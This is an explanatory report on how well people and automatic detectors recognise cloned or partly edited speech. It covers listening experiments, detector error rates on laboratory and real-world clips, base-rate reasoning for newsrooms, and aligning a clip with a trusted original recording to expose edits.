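The largest of these naturalness tests is an online game in which players hear a clip and judge whether it is real or fake. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) analysed 35,532 answers from 1,768 players. The fakes came from 138 systems. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes overall but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which is close to Barrington and colleagues' figure for ElevenLabs.

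| Test | Fakes used | Fakes recognised | Real voices recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | ElevenLabs clones | 60.8% | 67.4% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test of clones | ElevenLabs clones, checked for faults | 42% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, second test of clones | The same clones, mixed with generic AI voices | 30% | 72% |
| Müller and Choong | 138 systems of many kinds | 71.2% | 64.1% |

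In the 2021 version of the game, players recognised 72.7% of the real recordings as real. In the later version this fell to 64.1%, and Müller and Choong conclude from this that people have become more suspicious of genuine speech.

The British experiments suggest another explanation, that better fakes make real voices seem less trustworthy. In October 2024, Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 real recordings to two groups on the same day. The group that heard them alongside generic AI voices called 81% of them human, but the group that heard them alongside clones called only 62% human. Public opinion can't have changed between the two groups, so the better fakes must have caused the difference. The 2021 players heard fakes from only 13 older systems, so some of the fall in the game may have the same cause. Either way, a public that hears many good clones may reject more genuine recordings,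 which would add to the liar's dividend.

Practice helps a little. Players averaged 67.0% in their first five rounds and 71.0% after more than 15, and stopped improving after about 20. But the game revealed the answer after each clip, which doesn't happen on social media. In Mai, Bray and colleagues' *Warning* (2023), 529 people recognised 73% of fakes, and hearing examples of fakes beforehand improved results only slightly.

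### Simulated scam calls

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest score. The researchers played 16 openings of scam calls, half spoken by people and half by AI, to 22 Americans. They describe the result, 37.5% of answers correct, as below chance.

That description is misleading, because listeners could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong. Someone guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time, not half. The study's sensitivity score was about zero, which suggests that listeners couldn't tell the voices apart, not that they were reliably wrong. The experiment was also very small, with only two human speakers and two AI voices. The AI voices were stock products that didn't imitate anyone, so the study doesn't measure how well people recognise clones.

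The study is more useful for the reasons listeners gave. Many took an "um", a pause or a stumble as a sign of a human speaker. The researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both the people and the AI, so these clues were useless. Some listeners also distrusted voices that sounded too smooth or clear, which would lead them to distrust experienced public speakers as well.

Barrington and colleagues found that listeners often mentioned background noise, although it had no measurable effect on how well they did. The most successful listeners mentioned the pace of speech more often than others did.

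### Does it sound like that person?

For their identity test, Barrington and colleagues played another 304 people pairs of clips with different words in each clip and asked, without mentioning AI, whether the same person was speaking in both. The typical (median) listener answered "same" for 83.3% of the pairs of a real voice and its clone, compared with 100% for two real clips of one person and 11.1% for two different people with similar voices. Listeners usually accepted a clone as the person it imitated, but less consistently than they accepted the real person.

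Tang and Groh asked the same question about public figures in VIPBench, the collection of listeners' judgments they used to test speech models. They used Sonic 3, a commercial system from Cartesia, to clone the voices of 100 American celebrities from interviews and podcasts. Each of the 1,290 listeners heard a real recording of a celebrity followed by a second recording. When the second voice belonged to somebody else, that person matched the celebrity in gender, accent group and age bracket, which made the task harder.

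| Second recording | Pairs | Judgments | Answered "same speaker" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 100 | 3,676 | 91% |
| A different recording of the same person | 400 | 15,988 | 69% |
| A clone of the same person | 400 | 4,024 | 59% |
| A real recording of somebody else | 400 | 15,675 | 26% |
| A clone of somebody else | 400 | 4,027 | 27% |
| A blend of two people's cloned voices | 8,100 | 81,486 | 38% |

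Most of the 124,876 judgments are about the blends, and the result for clones is based on about 4,000. The ten most active listeners made 30% of all the judgments.

The paper's abstract stresses that listeners took a clone and its source for different people in 41% of responses. That figure alone makes the clones look worse than they were, because listeners also heard different people in 31% of the pairs in which both recordings were genuine. Cloning therefore accounts for only about ten of the 41 percentage points.

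The comparison is fair because Tang and Groh made each clone from the same recording they used in the matching genuine pair. If 26% is the score for a different person and 69% is the score for the real person, the clones scored about three-quarters of the way from the first to the second.

People reject genuine pairs because a voice changes with mood, audience, health and microphone. When the two clips came from different interviews rather than the same one, the share of "same" answers fell by 22 percentage points, more than twice the effect of cloning. This probably also explains why Barrington and colleagues' listeners did much better with genuine pairs. The speakers in that study had recorded all their clips for one project, so their voices and the recording conditions would have varied much less.

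A listener's sense that a recording "doesn't sound like her" is therefore weak evidence that it is a clone. On these figures, listeners would think this about 41 of every 100 clones and 31 of every 100 genuine recordings.

Clones also vary in quality. Most listeners accepted the clone in more than half of the 400 pairs and rejected it in 26%. A forger can choose which clip to publish, so the average is a poor guide to how convincing a published fake will be.

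### Familiar voices

All the speakers in VIPBench are famous, but listeners usually didn't recognise them. Tang and Groh asked listeners to pick the first speaker's name from a list of four or answer "I don't know". Listeners didn't pick the right name in 78.4% of judgments, and some of the correct answers must have been guesses. The results therefore mainly describe how people compare unfamiliar voices. Tang and Groh don't separately report how often people who knew a voice accepted its clone.

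Knowing a voice could make a clone easier or harder to detect. Earlier research cited by Tang and Groh found that familiar listeners are less likely to mistake two genuine recordings of one person for recordings of two people. Kanber, Lally and colleagues report in *Representations of personally-familiar voices are better resolved in the brain* (2025) that the brain also represents the voices of people we know personally more distinctly. That should help a friend or colleague notice what a clone gets wrong. But someone used to hearing a senator tired, hoarse or angry may excuse a clone that sounds slightly off.

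*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* gives some support to the idea that familiar listeners notice flaws. Researchers cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other, and 47 participants rated clones and recordings of themselves and their friend. The participants judged the clones less trustworthy, competent and attractive than the recordings, or at best about equal. Strangers tended to prefer the clones. The ratings measure impressions and don't show that friends would have identified the clones as fake.

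Most voters know a president's voice from television, so it is more familiar to them than a stranger's but less familiar than a friend's. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, tested two of the best-known voices in the country by asking 206 people whether they were hearing Donald Trump or Joe Biden, or an actor imitating one of them. With sound alone, listeners correctly identified 76% of the genuine clips and about 85% of the imitations.

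### Accent and length

A clone may lose some of a speaker's accent, and listeners can notice. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three commercial services to clone 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. For two of the services, the 67 listeners rated the accented speakers' clones as less like the originals than the standard speakers' clones were. For the third, ElevenLabs, the difference was too small to be reliable, but its clones had the lowest similarity ratings overall.

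Listeners found the clones easier to understand than the real speakers, especially when the real speakers had strong accents. The software had probably made their pronunciation more standard. Yang and colleagues excluded listeners from the same broad dialect region as the accented speakers, so the people best able to notice a missing accent didn't take part.

The British participants in Lavan and colleagues' experiments were also more likely to call a voice human if it had a British accent rather than an American one. This tendency didn't consistently depend on whether the voice was real.

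In the naturalness test, Barrington and colleagues' listeners were more accurate on longer clips and on spontaneous speech. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 56.7% for clips of somebody reading and 76.7% for unscripted answers. The unscripted clips tended to be longer, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of length from that of spontaneity. In the identity test, longer clips made people more likely to answer "same".

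Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions. This may work if AI is writing the replies, because *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that most systems that converse by themselves still don't pass as human. In that study, the people most familiar with AI identified speakers correctly 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. But open-ended questions won't expose an impostor who uses live voice conversion.

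### Why listeners did better with political speeches

Groh and colleagues also tested complete fakes of Trump and Biden, and their first results look much more encouraging. In an experiment with 501 people, half the speeches were fabrications voiced by actors. Accuracy was 57% for people who only read a transcript, 81% for those who heard the sound and 86% for those who watched the video with sound. The words alone therefore helped little, and people relied mainly on how the speech sounded and looked.

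Synthetic voices removed much of this advantage. When the team replaced the actors with text-to-speech trained on the two presidents, accuracy fell to 65% for sound and 74% for video. The sound result is close to what Barrington and colleagues found with unknown speakers. Unlike participants in the first experiment, the 1,006 people in this one received no feedback, so the change of voice may not explain the whole drop.

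Video helped people spot fakes because the speaker's lips and face also had to match the words. A forger can avoid this by publishing only sound, or sound with still photographs, as in the Slovak clip about vote-buying.

Real footage can make a false voice more convincing. When Groh and colleagues put an actor's voice over genuine video of the president giving the same speech, people recognised the voice as an actor's about 75% of the time, compared with 85% for sound alone.

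### Is cloning now "indistinguishable"?

In December 2025 Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who studies deepfakes at the University at Buffalo, wrote in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* that voice cloning had crossed the "indistinguishable threshold". He was describing everyday situations and people without expert training, and he didn't cite a listening test. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026) are more cautious in the academic paper *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, where they call unaided human detection "unreliable" and note that audio quality and context affect the results.

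The evidence on naturalness largely supports Lyu when the clips are short, clean and well chosen. Lavan and colleagues' listeners could barely tell such clones from real voices, even though the clones were made with ElevenLabs' older model, Multilingual v2. Clones from later models are probably harder to recognise.

His claim goes too far when applied to identity. VIPBench's listeners accepted clones less often than genuine recordings. For blended voices, the share of "same" answers showed no sharp threshold, rising from 24% when the target's voice made up at most a tenth of the blend to 37% at about half and 50% at more than nine-tenths. Queen Mary University of London's press release about Lavan and colleagues' study, *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, could cause the same confusion, because the researchers never asked whether a clone sounded like its source.

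### What the tests leave out

Most participants knew that some of the recordings were fake and were listening for signs of it. In their last experiment, Groh and colleagues instead asked 200 people what came to mind after each clip, without mentioning authenticity. People expressed suspicion about only 13.0% of the synthetic audio clips and 8.6% of the real ones. These figures are probably a better guide to everyday listening than the 65% accuracy of people who were looking for fakes.

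The sound is also usually better in a test. Even the simulated scam calls were played to listeners as ordinary audio files. A phone line removes high and low frequencies and compresses the rest, which could hide a clone's flaws but could also make a genuine caller sound strange. Participants in these experiments also didn't risk losing money or offending a superior. The officials who received voicemails from the false Marco Rubio had to weigh any doubts about the voice against the risk of ignoring the real secretary of state.

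These experiments also left out partial fakes. If someone inserts a cloned "not" into a recording of a senator saying "I do agree", all but a fraction of a second of the clip is still real. The answers "human" and "the senator" would be correct for nearly the whole clip, but neither would show that the meaning had changed.

Listeners in these tests rarely have a reason to want a recording to be real. Lavan and colleagues used sentences from a passage about rainbows, so their listeners had no stake in whether a recording was genuine, unlike Slovak voters who heard the clip about vote-buying. Sun and colleagues describe an earlier study in which college students' judgments of real and fake audio shifted when the material had political connotations.

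## Automatic detectors and recordings that are only partly fake

A detector can examine a recording in pieces a fiftieth of a second long, so it might catch a cloned "not" that a listener would miss. The best detectors now have error rates below 2% on large collections of mostly laboratory-made fakes. They do much worse on short edits made with unfamiliar software and on clips collected from social media.

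### From sound to score

Most current detectors are built on a speech model that already exists. One such model, wav2vec 2.0, learned the patterns of speech by predicting hidden stretches of ordinary recordings. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection*, turned models like this into detectors with a simple design:

1. The speech model divides the recording into frames, 20 milliseconds apart, and describes each with a list of numbers.
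2. The detector averages these lists over the whole recording.
3. A classifier, trained on labelled real and fake speech, turns the average into a single score.
4. The user compares the score with a threshold and treats everything on one side of it as fake.

Older detectors learned only from labelled examples. Two of the best known, RawNet2 and AASIST, date from 2021. AASIST has about 300,000 adjustable values, and the largest model Ge and colleagues trained has 2.2 billion.

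A language model can also score a recording. In *VeriSpoof*, Xiao and Dang (2026) give their model a recording and measure how likely it is to answer with each of two sentences, one calling the speech synthetic and the other calling it genuine. The score is log p(synthetic) − log p(genuine), and a clip that scores above zero counts as fake.

A stricter threshold for calling a recording fake means that a detector flags fewer genuine recordings but misses more fakes. Researchers usually report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector makes both mistakes at the same rate. A detector with an EER of 5% flags 5% of genuine clips and misses 5% of fakes at that threshold.

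### Older signs of editing

Forensic examiners were looking for cuts in recordings long before synthetic speech was convincing. Equipment plugged into the mains often picks up a faint hum, and a cut can cause a sudden shift in the hum. A word recorded in another room carries that room's echo and background noise. Formats such as MP3 process sound in blocks of fixed length, so cutting and rejoining a file can leave the blocks misaligned.

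These signs can expose an edit that contains no synthetic speech, such as the removal of "not" from "I do not agree". But a battery-powered phone may record no hum, and compression by a social media platform can obscure the other signs.

Newer editing software leaves fewer signs of a change. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Partially Edited Audio* that a pasted word leaves a join at each end, but a word generated to fit the surrounding speech mostly doesn't. Some programs also pass the entire clip through a codec, which leaves traces of processing even in the unchanged words. A detector could reasonably flag the whole clip if the user wants to know which sound is original, or only the altered word if the user wants to know which words are.

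### Why a short edit is hard to find

At 50 frames per second, a 20-second speech has 1,000 frames, and a faked "not" lasting a fifth of a second takes up ten of them. A detector that averages over the whole recording mixes those ten frames with 990 genuine ones.

*SpeechVerifier* tested RawNet2 and AASIST on speech in which YourTTS had replaced between 10% and 90% of each recording. The detectors were baselines for the paper's own verification system.

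| Share of the recording replaced | RawNet2 EER | AASIST EER |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 39% |
| 25% | 37% | 42% |
| 50% | 38% | 39% |
| 75% | 34% | 31% |
| 90% | 27% | 33% |

Guessing would give 50%. Both detectors did better when more of the recording was fake, but they were poor even when 90% of it was, so the length of the edit can't be the only problem. RawNet2 also flagged 34% of the untouched recordings as fake. Neither result is much evidence of what a detector from 2026 can do.

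According to Zhang and colleagues, a detector's training matters more than its design. A detector trained only on wholly synthetic clips does badly on partial fakes, while one trained on short fake insertions can detect both.

### Locating the altered words

Software that points to the suspicious words is more useful than software that only scores the whole clip, because an editor then knows which passage to listen to. Most programs that locate fake speech label each 20-millisecond frame as real or fake. *Spoof Localization as Boundary Regression* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained instead to predict when each fake stretch starts and ends.

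On PartialSpoof, the standard English collection of partial fakes, the best version of the system had an equal error rate (EER) of 4.9%, measured per frame. The best earlier system in the comparison had 5.2%, and one from 2023 had 12.8%. The version that predicts times found about 95% of the fake stretches and located the start and end of each to within 10 milliseconds on average, which is precise enough to pick out a single short word.

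The same model did far worse on LlamaPartialSpoof, a collection made with different speech generators and editing methods. Without further training, its EER was between 24% and 35%, depending on the version of the model and the mix of clips. Training on examples from the new collection reduced the EER to about 3% or less. The model can evidently learn to find these edits, but people checking a suspect recording won't have examples from the forger to train it on in advance.

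Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness with newer editing software in *PartialEdit*. Detectors trained on PartialSpoof failed on edits made by neural speech editors, so the team published a collection of such edits for training. Xiao and colleagues later found that many of its labels gave the wrong end time for the fake stretch. Correcting the labels cut their model's EER from about 7% to 1%, so most of the apparent error had come from the incorrect labels.

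VeriSpoof caught 78.4% of the PartialEdit fakes when it answered immediately, and 99.6% when it first had to describe the recording and list any synthetic stretches. It had been trained on other examples from PartialEdit, so the test used a kind of edit it had already seen.

Detectors can also mistake a join for synthetic speech. Su, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Anchors and Editing Sensitivity in Partial Speech Spoofing*, inserted 0.4 seconds of genuine speech into another genuine recording of the same speaker. Their detector's false-alarm rate was 25.6% on these splices, compared with 2.9% on unedited speech. Training it on similar splices cut the rate to 5.5%, but it then missed 22.3% of synthetic insertions, up from 9.0%.

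Whether such an alarm is false depends on what the user wants to know. If somebody spliced in the "not" from another speech by the same senator, a warning about that word would be useful, even though the word isn't synthetic. But the user couldn't tell from the score whether the software had reacted to a cloned word, a malicious splice or a producer's removal of a cough.

### Fakes that circulated in public

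*Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022) introduced *In-the-Wild*, a collection of about 38 hours of real and fake recordings of 58 politicians and other public figures. The paper reported that detectors' error rates were 200% to 1,000% higher on *In-the-Wild* than on ASVspoof 2019, the main laboratory collection, and that many did no better than guessing. Training the detector RawNet2 on all of ASVspoof 2019 didn't help, probably because every part of that collection came from the same set of studio recordings.

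*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages that people had flagged as suspicious on social media or submitted to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. It measured them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine clip, so guessing would give 0.5. Three open detectors that had scored 0.99 or more in the laboratory scored between 0.43 and 0.58 on this collection, an average fall of 48%.

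Ge and colleagues' results show how far detectors have recovered since.

| Detector | EER on In-the-Wild | EER on Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| AASIST | 43.0% | 55.2% |
| Ge and colleagues' largest model, without training on either collection | 1.2% | 27.8% |
| A smaller model of theirs, after training on part of Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Not reported | 8.3% to 11.9%, depending on clip length |

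Detectors have recovered on In-the-Wild, and several systems now have error rates near 1%. But its fakes date from before 2022, so those error rates are for voice generators that few forgers would choose today. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out that neither In-the-Wild nor Deepfake-Eval-2024 includes fakes from the newest generators of 2024 and 2025.

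A detector can be kept up to date without retraining. *Can External Sources Help the Knowledge Cut-off Issues in Audio Deepfake Detection?* (2025) describes a system that looks up similar recordings in a database of known real and fake speech and classifies the new recording by a vote of their labels. It had an equal error rate (EER) of 12% to 15% on Deepfake-Eval-2024. Somebody still has to find and label new fakes for the database.

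The most accurate commercial audio detector that Chandra and colleagues tested was right 89% of the time, and the best retrained open detector was right 86% of the time. The commercial figure may be too high, because some of the labels used to score the detectors were partly based on commercial detectors' results. When the team couldn't trace a clip to its source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors flagged it.

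Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained analysts are at least 90% accurate, but they base this on how often their labellers agreed, and labellers can agree on a wrong answer.

### What makes detectors fail

Unfamiliar voice generators are a major cause of detector errors. Xiao and Dang trained one version of VeriSpoof without Codecfake, a collection of speech made with neural codecs, and it had an equal error rate (EER) of 5.0% on that collection. A second version, whose much larger training set included examples from Codecfake, had an EER of 0.1%. An average over many test sets can hide this dependence on training data. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) set up a public leaderboard with 14 test collections because many systems did badly on speech unlike their training data. The system in *Teffic-Audio* (2026) has the leading result, 1.45% across all 14.

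Detectors can also learn to rely on accidental differences between the genuine and fake recordings in their training data. If the genuine recordings begin with a short silence and the fakes don't, software can score well by measuring the silence. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* warns that such flaws in the data have made detectors look better than they are.

Ordinary processing hides the traces that detectors rely on. VeriSpoof's first version made no errors on the LibriSeVoc collection, but its equal error rate rose to 10.3% when Xiao and Dang added noise, echo and compression. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, background music lowered the accuracy of retrained detectors by 18%, mainly because they missed more fakes, while other background noise lowered it by about 8%. Fakes commonly have added music, and adding it takes no special skill.

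Real background sound may make a synthetic voice harder to detect, as when a senator's cloned voice is placed over real crowd noise. In *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (2026), two detectors built on an audio language model had equal error rates of about 23% when only the speech was fake, but 17% when the background was fake too.

Retrained detectors were about 7% less accurate on non-English clips in Deepfake-Eval-2024. A threshold that suits one language can also fail in another. VeriSpoof's second version used a single threshold for all its tests and flagged 92.9% of genuine Russian audiobook recordings as fake. It still separated real from fake Russian speech, with an equal error rate below 2%, but its scores for all Russian speech were shifted towards "fake". Xiao and Dang recommend setting the threshold with genuine speech of the kind the user intends to check.

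### Most flagged clips can be genuine

When fakes are rare, a detector's false alarms can outnumber its correct ones, as happens with human listeners. If one clip in 100 is fake and a detector is right 90% of the time on both real and fake clips, then in 1,000 clips it will correctly flag nine of the ten fakes and wrongly flag 99 of the 990 genuine clips. Only nine of the 108 flagged clips, or about 8%, will be fake.

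In general, if p is the share of clips that are fake, t is the share of fakes the detector catches and f is the share of genuine clips it flags, the probability that a flagged clip is fake is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

With a detector that is right 99% of the time, the share of flagged clips that are fake rises only to 50% in this example. The share of fakes among the clips tested matters just as much. If journalists send the 90% detector only clips they have good reason to doubt, and half of those are fake, then 90% of the flagged clips will be fake.

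Xiao and colleagues set out how a user should choose a threshold. The user should call a clip fake only if its score is sufficiently more common among fakes than among genuine clips. The required ratio is

((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed fake).

If one clip in 100 is fake and both mistakes are equally harmful, a detector's score justifies calling a clip fake only if that score is at least 99 times as common among fakes as among real recordings. A newspaper that would suffer more from calling a real recording fake than from staying silent about a fake one should require an even higher ratio.

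The EER can't replace this calculation, because it doesn't reflect how many fakes are in circulation or how serious each mistake is. A detector's EER also comes from one particular test, and the supplier may have set a different threshold from the one at which the EER is measured.

### What a newsroom can conclude from a score

A high score is a good reason to investigate a clip further, especially if the detector has done well on similar recordings. A journalist could first test the detector on several genuine recordings of the same politician, in the same language and from the same platform. If it flags many of them as fake, a high score for the disputed clip is weak evidence.

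A detector's score of "97% fake" means a 97% chance that the clip is fake only if the supplier has calibrated the detector on clips known to be real or fake, and the newsroom's clips contain about the same share of fakes as those clips. A newspaper that reports a result should name the tool and say how it performs on comparable material.

A low score means only that the detector found no strong sign of synthetic speech. It doesn't rule out a mimic, a misleading cut or a single cloned word, so it can't justify a headline calling the recording authentic.

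General-purpose AI models are a poor substitute for a dedicated detector. Xiao and Dang asked six openly available models that accept audio whether recordings were genuine. The models averaged between 52% and 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, while VeriSpoof scored about 96% on the same recordings. The newest commercial assistants weren't tested and may do better. The unnamed AI tools said to have verified the supposed Karen Bass recording could have been general-purpose models or dedicated detectors.

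Running a clip through several detectors reduces mistakes much only if the detectors tend to make different errors. If three 90% detectors made their errors independently and all flagged the same clip, the probability in the earlier example would rise from 8% to 88%. If all three tended to make the same errors, it would stay close to 8%.

Different detectors are likely to make the same errors, because many use the same pretrained speech models and public training collections. Xiao and Dang's comparison includes four open systems built on the speech model XLS-R. All four had error rates below 0.5% on ASVspoof 2019 but between 33% and 38% on Codecfake. These averages don't prove that the four failed on the same clips, but they do show that all four perform poorly on codec-made fakes. A journalist who checked such a fake with all four could easily get the same wrong answer from each.

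Agreement between tools is stronger evidence if their makers used different training data and methods. Commercial suppliers often keep their training data secret, so a newsroom usually can't tell how independent two products are. If a detector flags a recording and an examiner also finds a jump in its mains hum, the examiner's finding adds more than a second score from similar software would, because it relies on different evidence.

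## Checking a clip against a trusted recording

A journalist who finds the original recording of a speech has better evidence than any detector's score. In 2020, Shan and Tsai automated the comparison of a clip with its original. Their system needs a store of unedited recordings from trusted sources such as news agencies. It finds the recording the clip came from, lines the two up, and checks whether the sound matches at each moment of the clip.

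### Finding the original

Shan and Tsai described the search for a matching recording as "solved for all practical purposes", because commercial services already identify songs and copyrighted material. These services compute short codes from a few seconds of sound and look for the same codes in a database.

Speech is harder to find than music. In *Applicability and Generalization of Audio Fingerprinting Methods to Speech*, Altwlkany, Selmanovic and colleagues (2026) distorted recordings of 110 English speakers and counted how many codes three programs traced back correctly. When background noise was 20 decibels quieter than the speech, the best program traced 88.4%, compared with 99.9% for music. When the noise was only 5 decibels quieter, the figures were 59.9% and 98.3%. But this program makes about ten codes per second of sound, so a search can succeed even if many of them fail. Shan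 and Tsai's optimism seems justified for clean copies of a broadcast, but less so for a recording made on a phone in a noisy hall.

Changing the pitch by half a semitone made the oldest of the three programs fail almost completely, while the best still traced about 98% of the codes. Someone could therefore easily hide a clip's origin from a badly chosen search program.

When one of the search programs failed on pitch-shifted speech, it returned another recording by the same speaker 29.7% of the time, but never one with the same words. In an archive of one president's speeches, every wrong result would have the right voice, so a search result alone doesn't confirm where a clip came from. Politicians also repeat lines from one rally to the next, so a short clip of a repeated line could come from any of several speeches.

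### Describing each moment with 39 numbers

The system divides the clip and the trusted recording (the reference) into overlapping frames. Each frame covers 25 milliseconds and starts 10 milliseconds after the one before, so ten seconds of speech gives about 1,000 frames. The software describes each frame with 39 numbers:

- 13 summarise how the sound's energy is spread between low and high frequencies, which helps to distinguish one vowel or consonant from another;
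- 13 measure how quickly those values are changing;
- 13 measure whether the changes are speeding up or slowing down.

The distance between two frames is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. Two copies of the same moment are a small distance apart even if one is more heavily compressed.

### Lining up the two recordings

Let C[i, j] be the distance between frame i of the clip and frame j of the reference. Let D[i, j] be the cost of the cheapest way to line up the clip as far as frame i, ending at frame j of the reference. The program fills in D with this rule:

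D[i, j] = min( D[i−1, j−1] + C[i, j], D[i−1, j] + α, D[i, j−1] + γ )

At each point, the program takes the cheapest of three steps:

- **Pair the two frames** and pay the distance between them.
- **Skip a frame of the clip** and pay the penalty α. This suits inserted speech, which has no counterpart in the reference.
- **Skip a frame of the reference** and pay the penalty γ. This suits speech that somebody has cut out of the clip.

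A clip can begin anywhere in a speech, so the first row is D[0, j] = C[0, j]. In the first column, the program can only skip clip frames, so D[i, 0] = D[i−1, 0] + α. After filling in the last row, it finds the smallest value there and traces the steps back to the start.

Shan and Tsai set γ to 1 and found that anything from 0.1 to 5 worked about as well. At zero, the program could jump any distance through the reference without penalty. Setting α takes more care because it should be more than the distance between matching frames but less than the distance between unrelated ones. If α is too high, the program pairs inserted speech with unrelated sound, and if it is too low, skipping the whole clip gives the lowest total penalty. To set α, the system measures the distance from each clip frame to its closest reference frame and doubles the median.

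Suppose the clip is "I do agree" and the reference is "I do not agree". Each word counts as one frame, to keep the table small. The distance is 2 between two copies of the same word and 10 between different words. Then α is 4 and γ is 1.

| Clip | Reference: "I" | "do" | "not" | "agree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | **2** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "do" | 6 | **4** | **5** | 6 |
| "agree" | 10 | 8 | 9 | **7** |

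The smallest value in the last row is 7, under "agree". The bold numbers show the path that leads there. The program pairs "I" with "I" and "do" with "do", skips "not", and pairs "agree" with "agree", for a total of 2 + 2 + 1 + 2. The sideways step from 4 to 5 marks the missing word. In a real recording, "not" would take up about 20 frames, so the path would have about 20 sideways steps, showing where the cut was and how much speech it removed.

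Dynamic time warping, a common way to align recordings, handles faster or slower speech by pairing one frame with several, but it can't skip any frame along its path. In the example, "not" would have to pair with "do" or "agree" at a distance of 10, which raises the total distance of the correct alignment to 16. Pairing the clip's "agree" with the reference's "not", and stopping there, gives a total of only 14, so dynamic time warping would select that wrong alignment. A longer stretch of matching speech after the cut would usually give the correct alignment the lower total, but the path could still go wrong near the edit.

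### A verdict for each frame

A small neural network then labels every clip frame as matching or not matching. For each step on the path, it receives the type of step and the distance between the two frames. The most accurate version reads the path forwards and backwards, so it can use what comes before and after each frame.

If "not" is cut from "I do not agree", the deleted word has no frames in the clip to label. The remaining words all match the reference, so the edit can't be detected from the frame labels alone. It shows up only as a jump in the alignment, so a practical tool would have to report both the labels and the jumps.

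### The experiment with Trump's speeches

Shan and Tsai tested the system on 50 recordings of Donald Trump from the White House's YouTube channel, made in 2017 and 2018 and each one to three minutes long. They took 10 ten-second excerpts from each recording and made four versions of each excerpt: one untouched, one with an insertion, one with a deletion and one with a replacement. The inserted and replacement speech came from other Trump recordings, so the voice was always his. This gave 2,000 clips for each length of edit, and the team kept 30% for testing.

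With two-second edits, the alignment misplaced 0.29% of frames by more than 50 milliseconds, compared with 2.90% for the best version of dynamic time warping. The table shows the equal error rate (EER) for labelling frames as matching or not matching.

| Length of the edit | EER |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1.20% |
| 2 seconds | 0.43% |
| 1 second | 0.53% |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.28% |
| 0.2 seconds | 5.54% |
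| 0.1 seconds | 15.14% |

The network had trained only on two-second edits, which probably explains some of the errors at other lengths. Stronger compression of the clips made almost no difference.

The experiment was easier than real use because each clip was a compressed copy of its reference file. Shan and Tsai's proposal depends on several news agencies recording the same speech, but they didn't test a clip from one microphone against a reference from another. A different microphone or the echo of the hall would increase the distance between frames that should match.

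### Can a fifth of a second change the meaning?

Adding or removing the word "not", which lasts only about a fifth of a second, can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Shan and Tsai nonetheless played down the weaker results for short edits, writing that it was "unclear in a practical sense" how far a single edit of less than a second could distort a recording.

In *On the physical origin of linguistic laws and lognormality in speech*, Torre, Luque and colleagues (2019) analysed about 300,000 words from interviews with 40 people in Ohio. The median word lasted 0.20 seconds, and nine out of ten lasted less than about 0.45 seconds. Politicians may speak more slowly on a stage, but an edit to a single word will usually affect less than a second of audio.

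How much this matters depends on the type of edit. Cutting "not" shifts everything after it by a fifth of a second, which the alignment can follow. Replacing "not" with a "now" of the same length would produce "I do now agree" without shifting anything. At an error rate of 5.54%, the network would flag about 19 of the 20 altered frames in a ten-second clip, but also about 54 of the 980 genuine ones, so the altered word would stand out only if the false alarms were scattered.

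Tsai's laboratory later developed a method that judges the clip as a whole. Lei, Wonghirundacha and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Cross Verification Using Dual Alignment Likelihood Ratio Test*, align each clip with its reference twice, once assuming that nobody has edited it and once allowing for edits. Where the two alignments disagree, the program works out which assumption explains the sound better:

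score = Σ [ ln(σ̃² / σ²) − z² + z̃² ]

The sum covers all 39 numbers in each disputed frame. σ² is the variance of the differences between clip and reference where the two alignments agree, and σ̃² is the variance expected between unrelated speech. z and z̃ are the number of standard deviations between the observed difference and the average under the "unedited" and "edited" assumptions, respectively. A positive score favours "unedited".

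In tests with 20 speakers, the method had an equal error rate (EER) of 0% for quarter-second deletions and 0.2% for quarter-second insertions, but 33% for quarter-second replacements. Some of those replacements may have swapped one silence for another, so the error rate for replaced speech is probably lower. For half-second replacements, the EER fell to 3.1%. The method would therefore catch a deleted "not" far more reliably than a "not" replaced with "now". Comparing speech-recognition transcripts of the two recordings could help catch the replacement.

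### Match, altered match or no match

A match means the clip's words and voice agree with the trusted recording. Lei and colleagues imagine a social media platform putting a green tick and the words "Verified against NBC" beside such a clip.

A tick showing that a clip matches a trusted recording would be misleading on some clips, because a matching clip can still leave out context. In September 2026, Trump joked that he would have been a "shitty" president if a new government website were his best achievement. *Left-Wing Influencers Push Out of Context Clip* (James, 2026) describes how several accounts posted the joke without its context, one of them as a four-second excerpt. That excerpt would match the recording perfectly. A link that plays the minute before and after the clip would be more useful than a tick.

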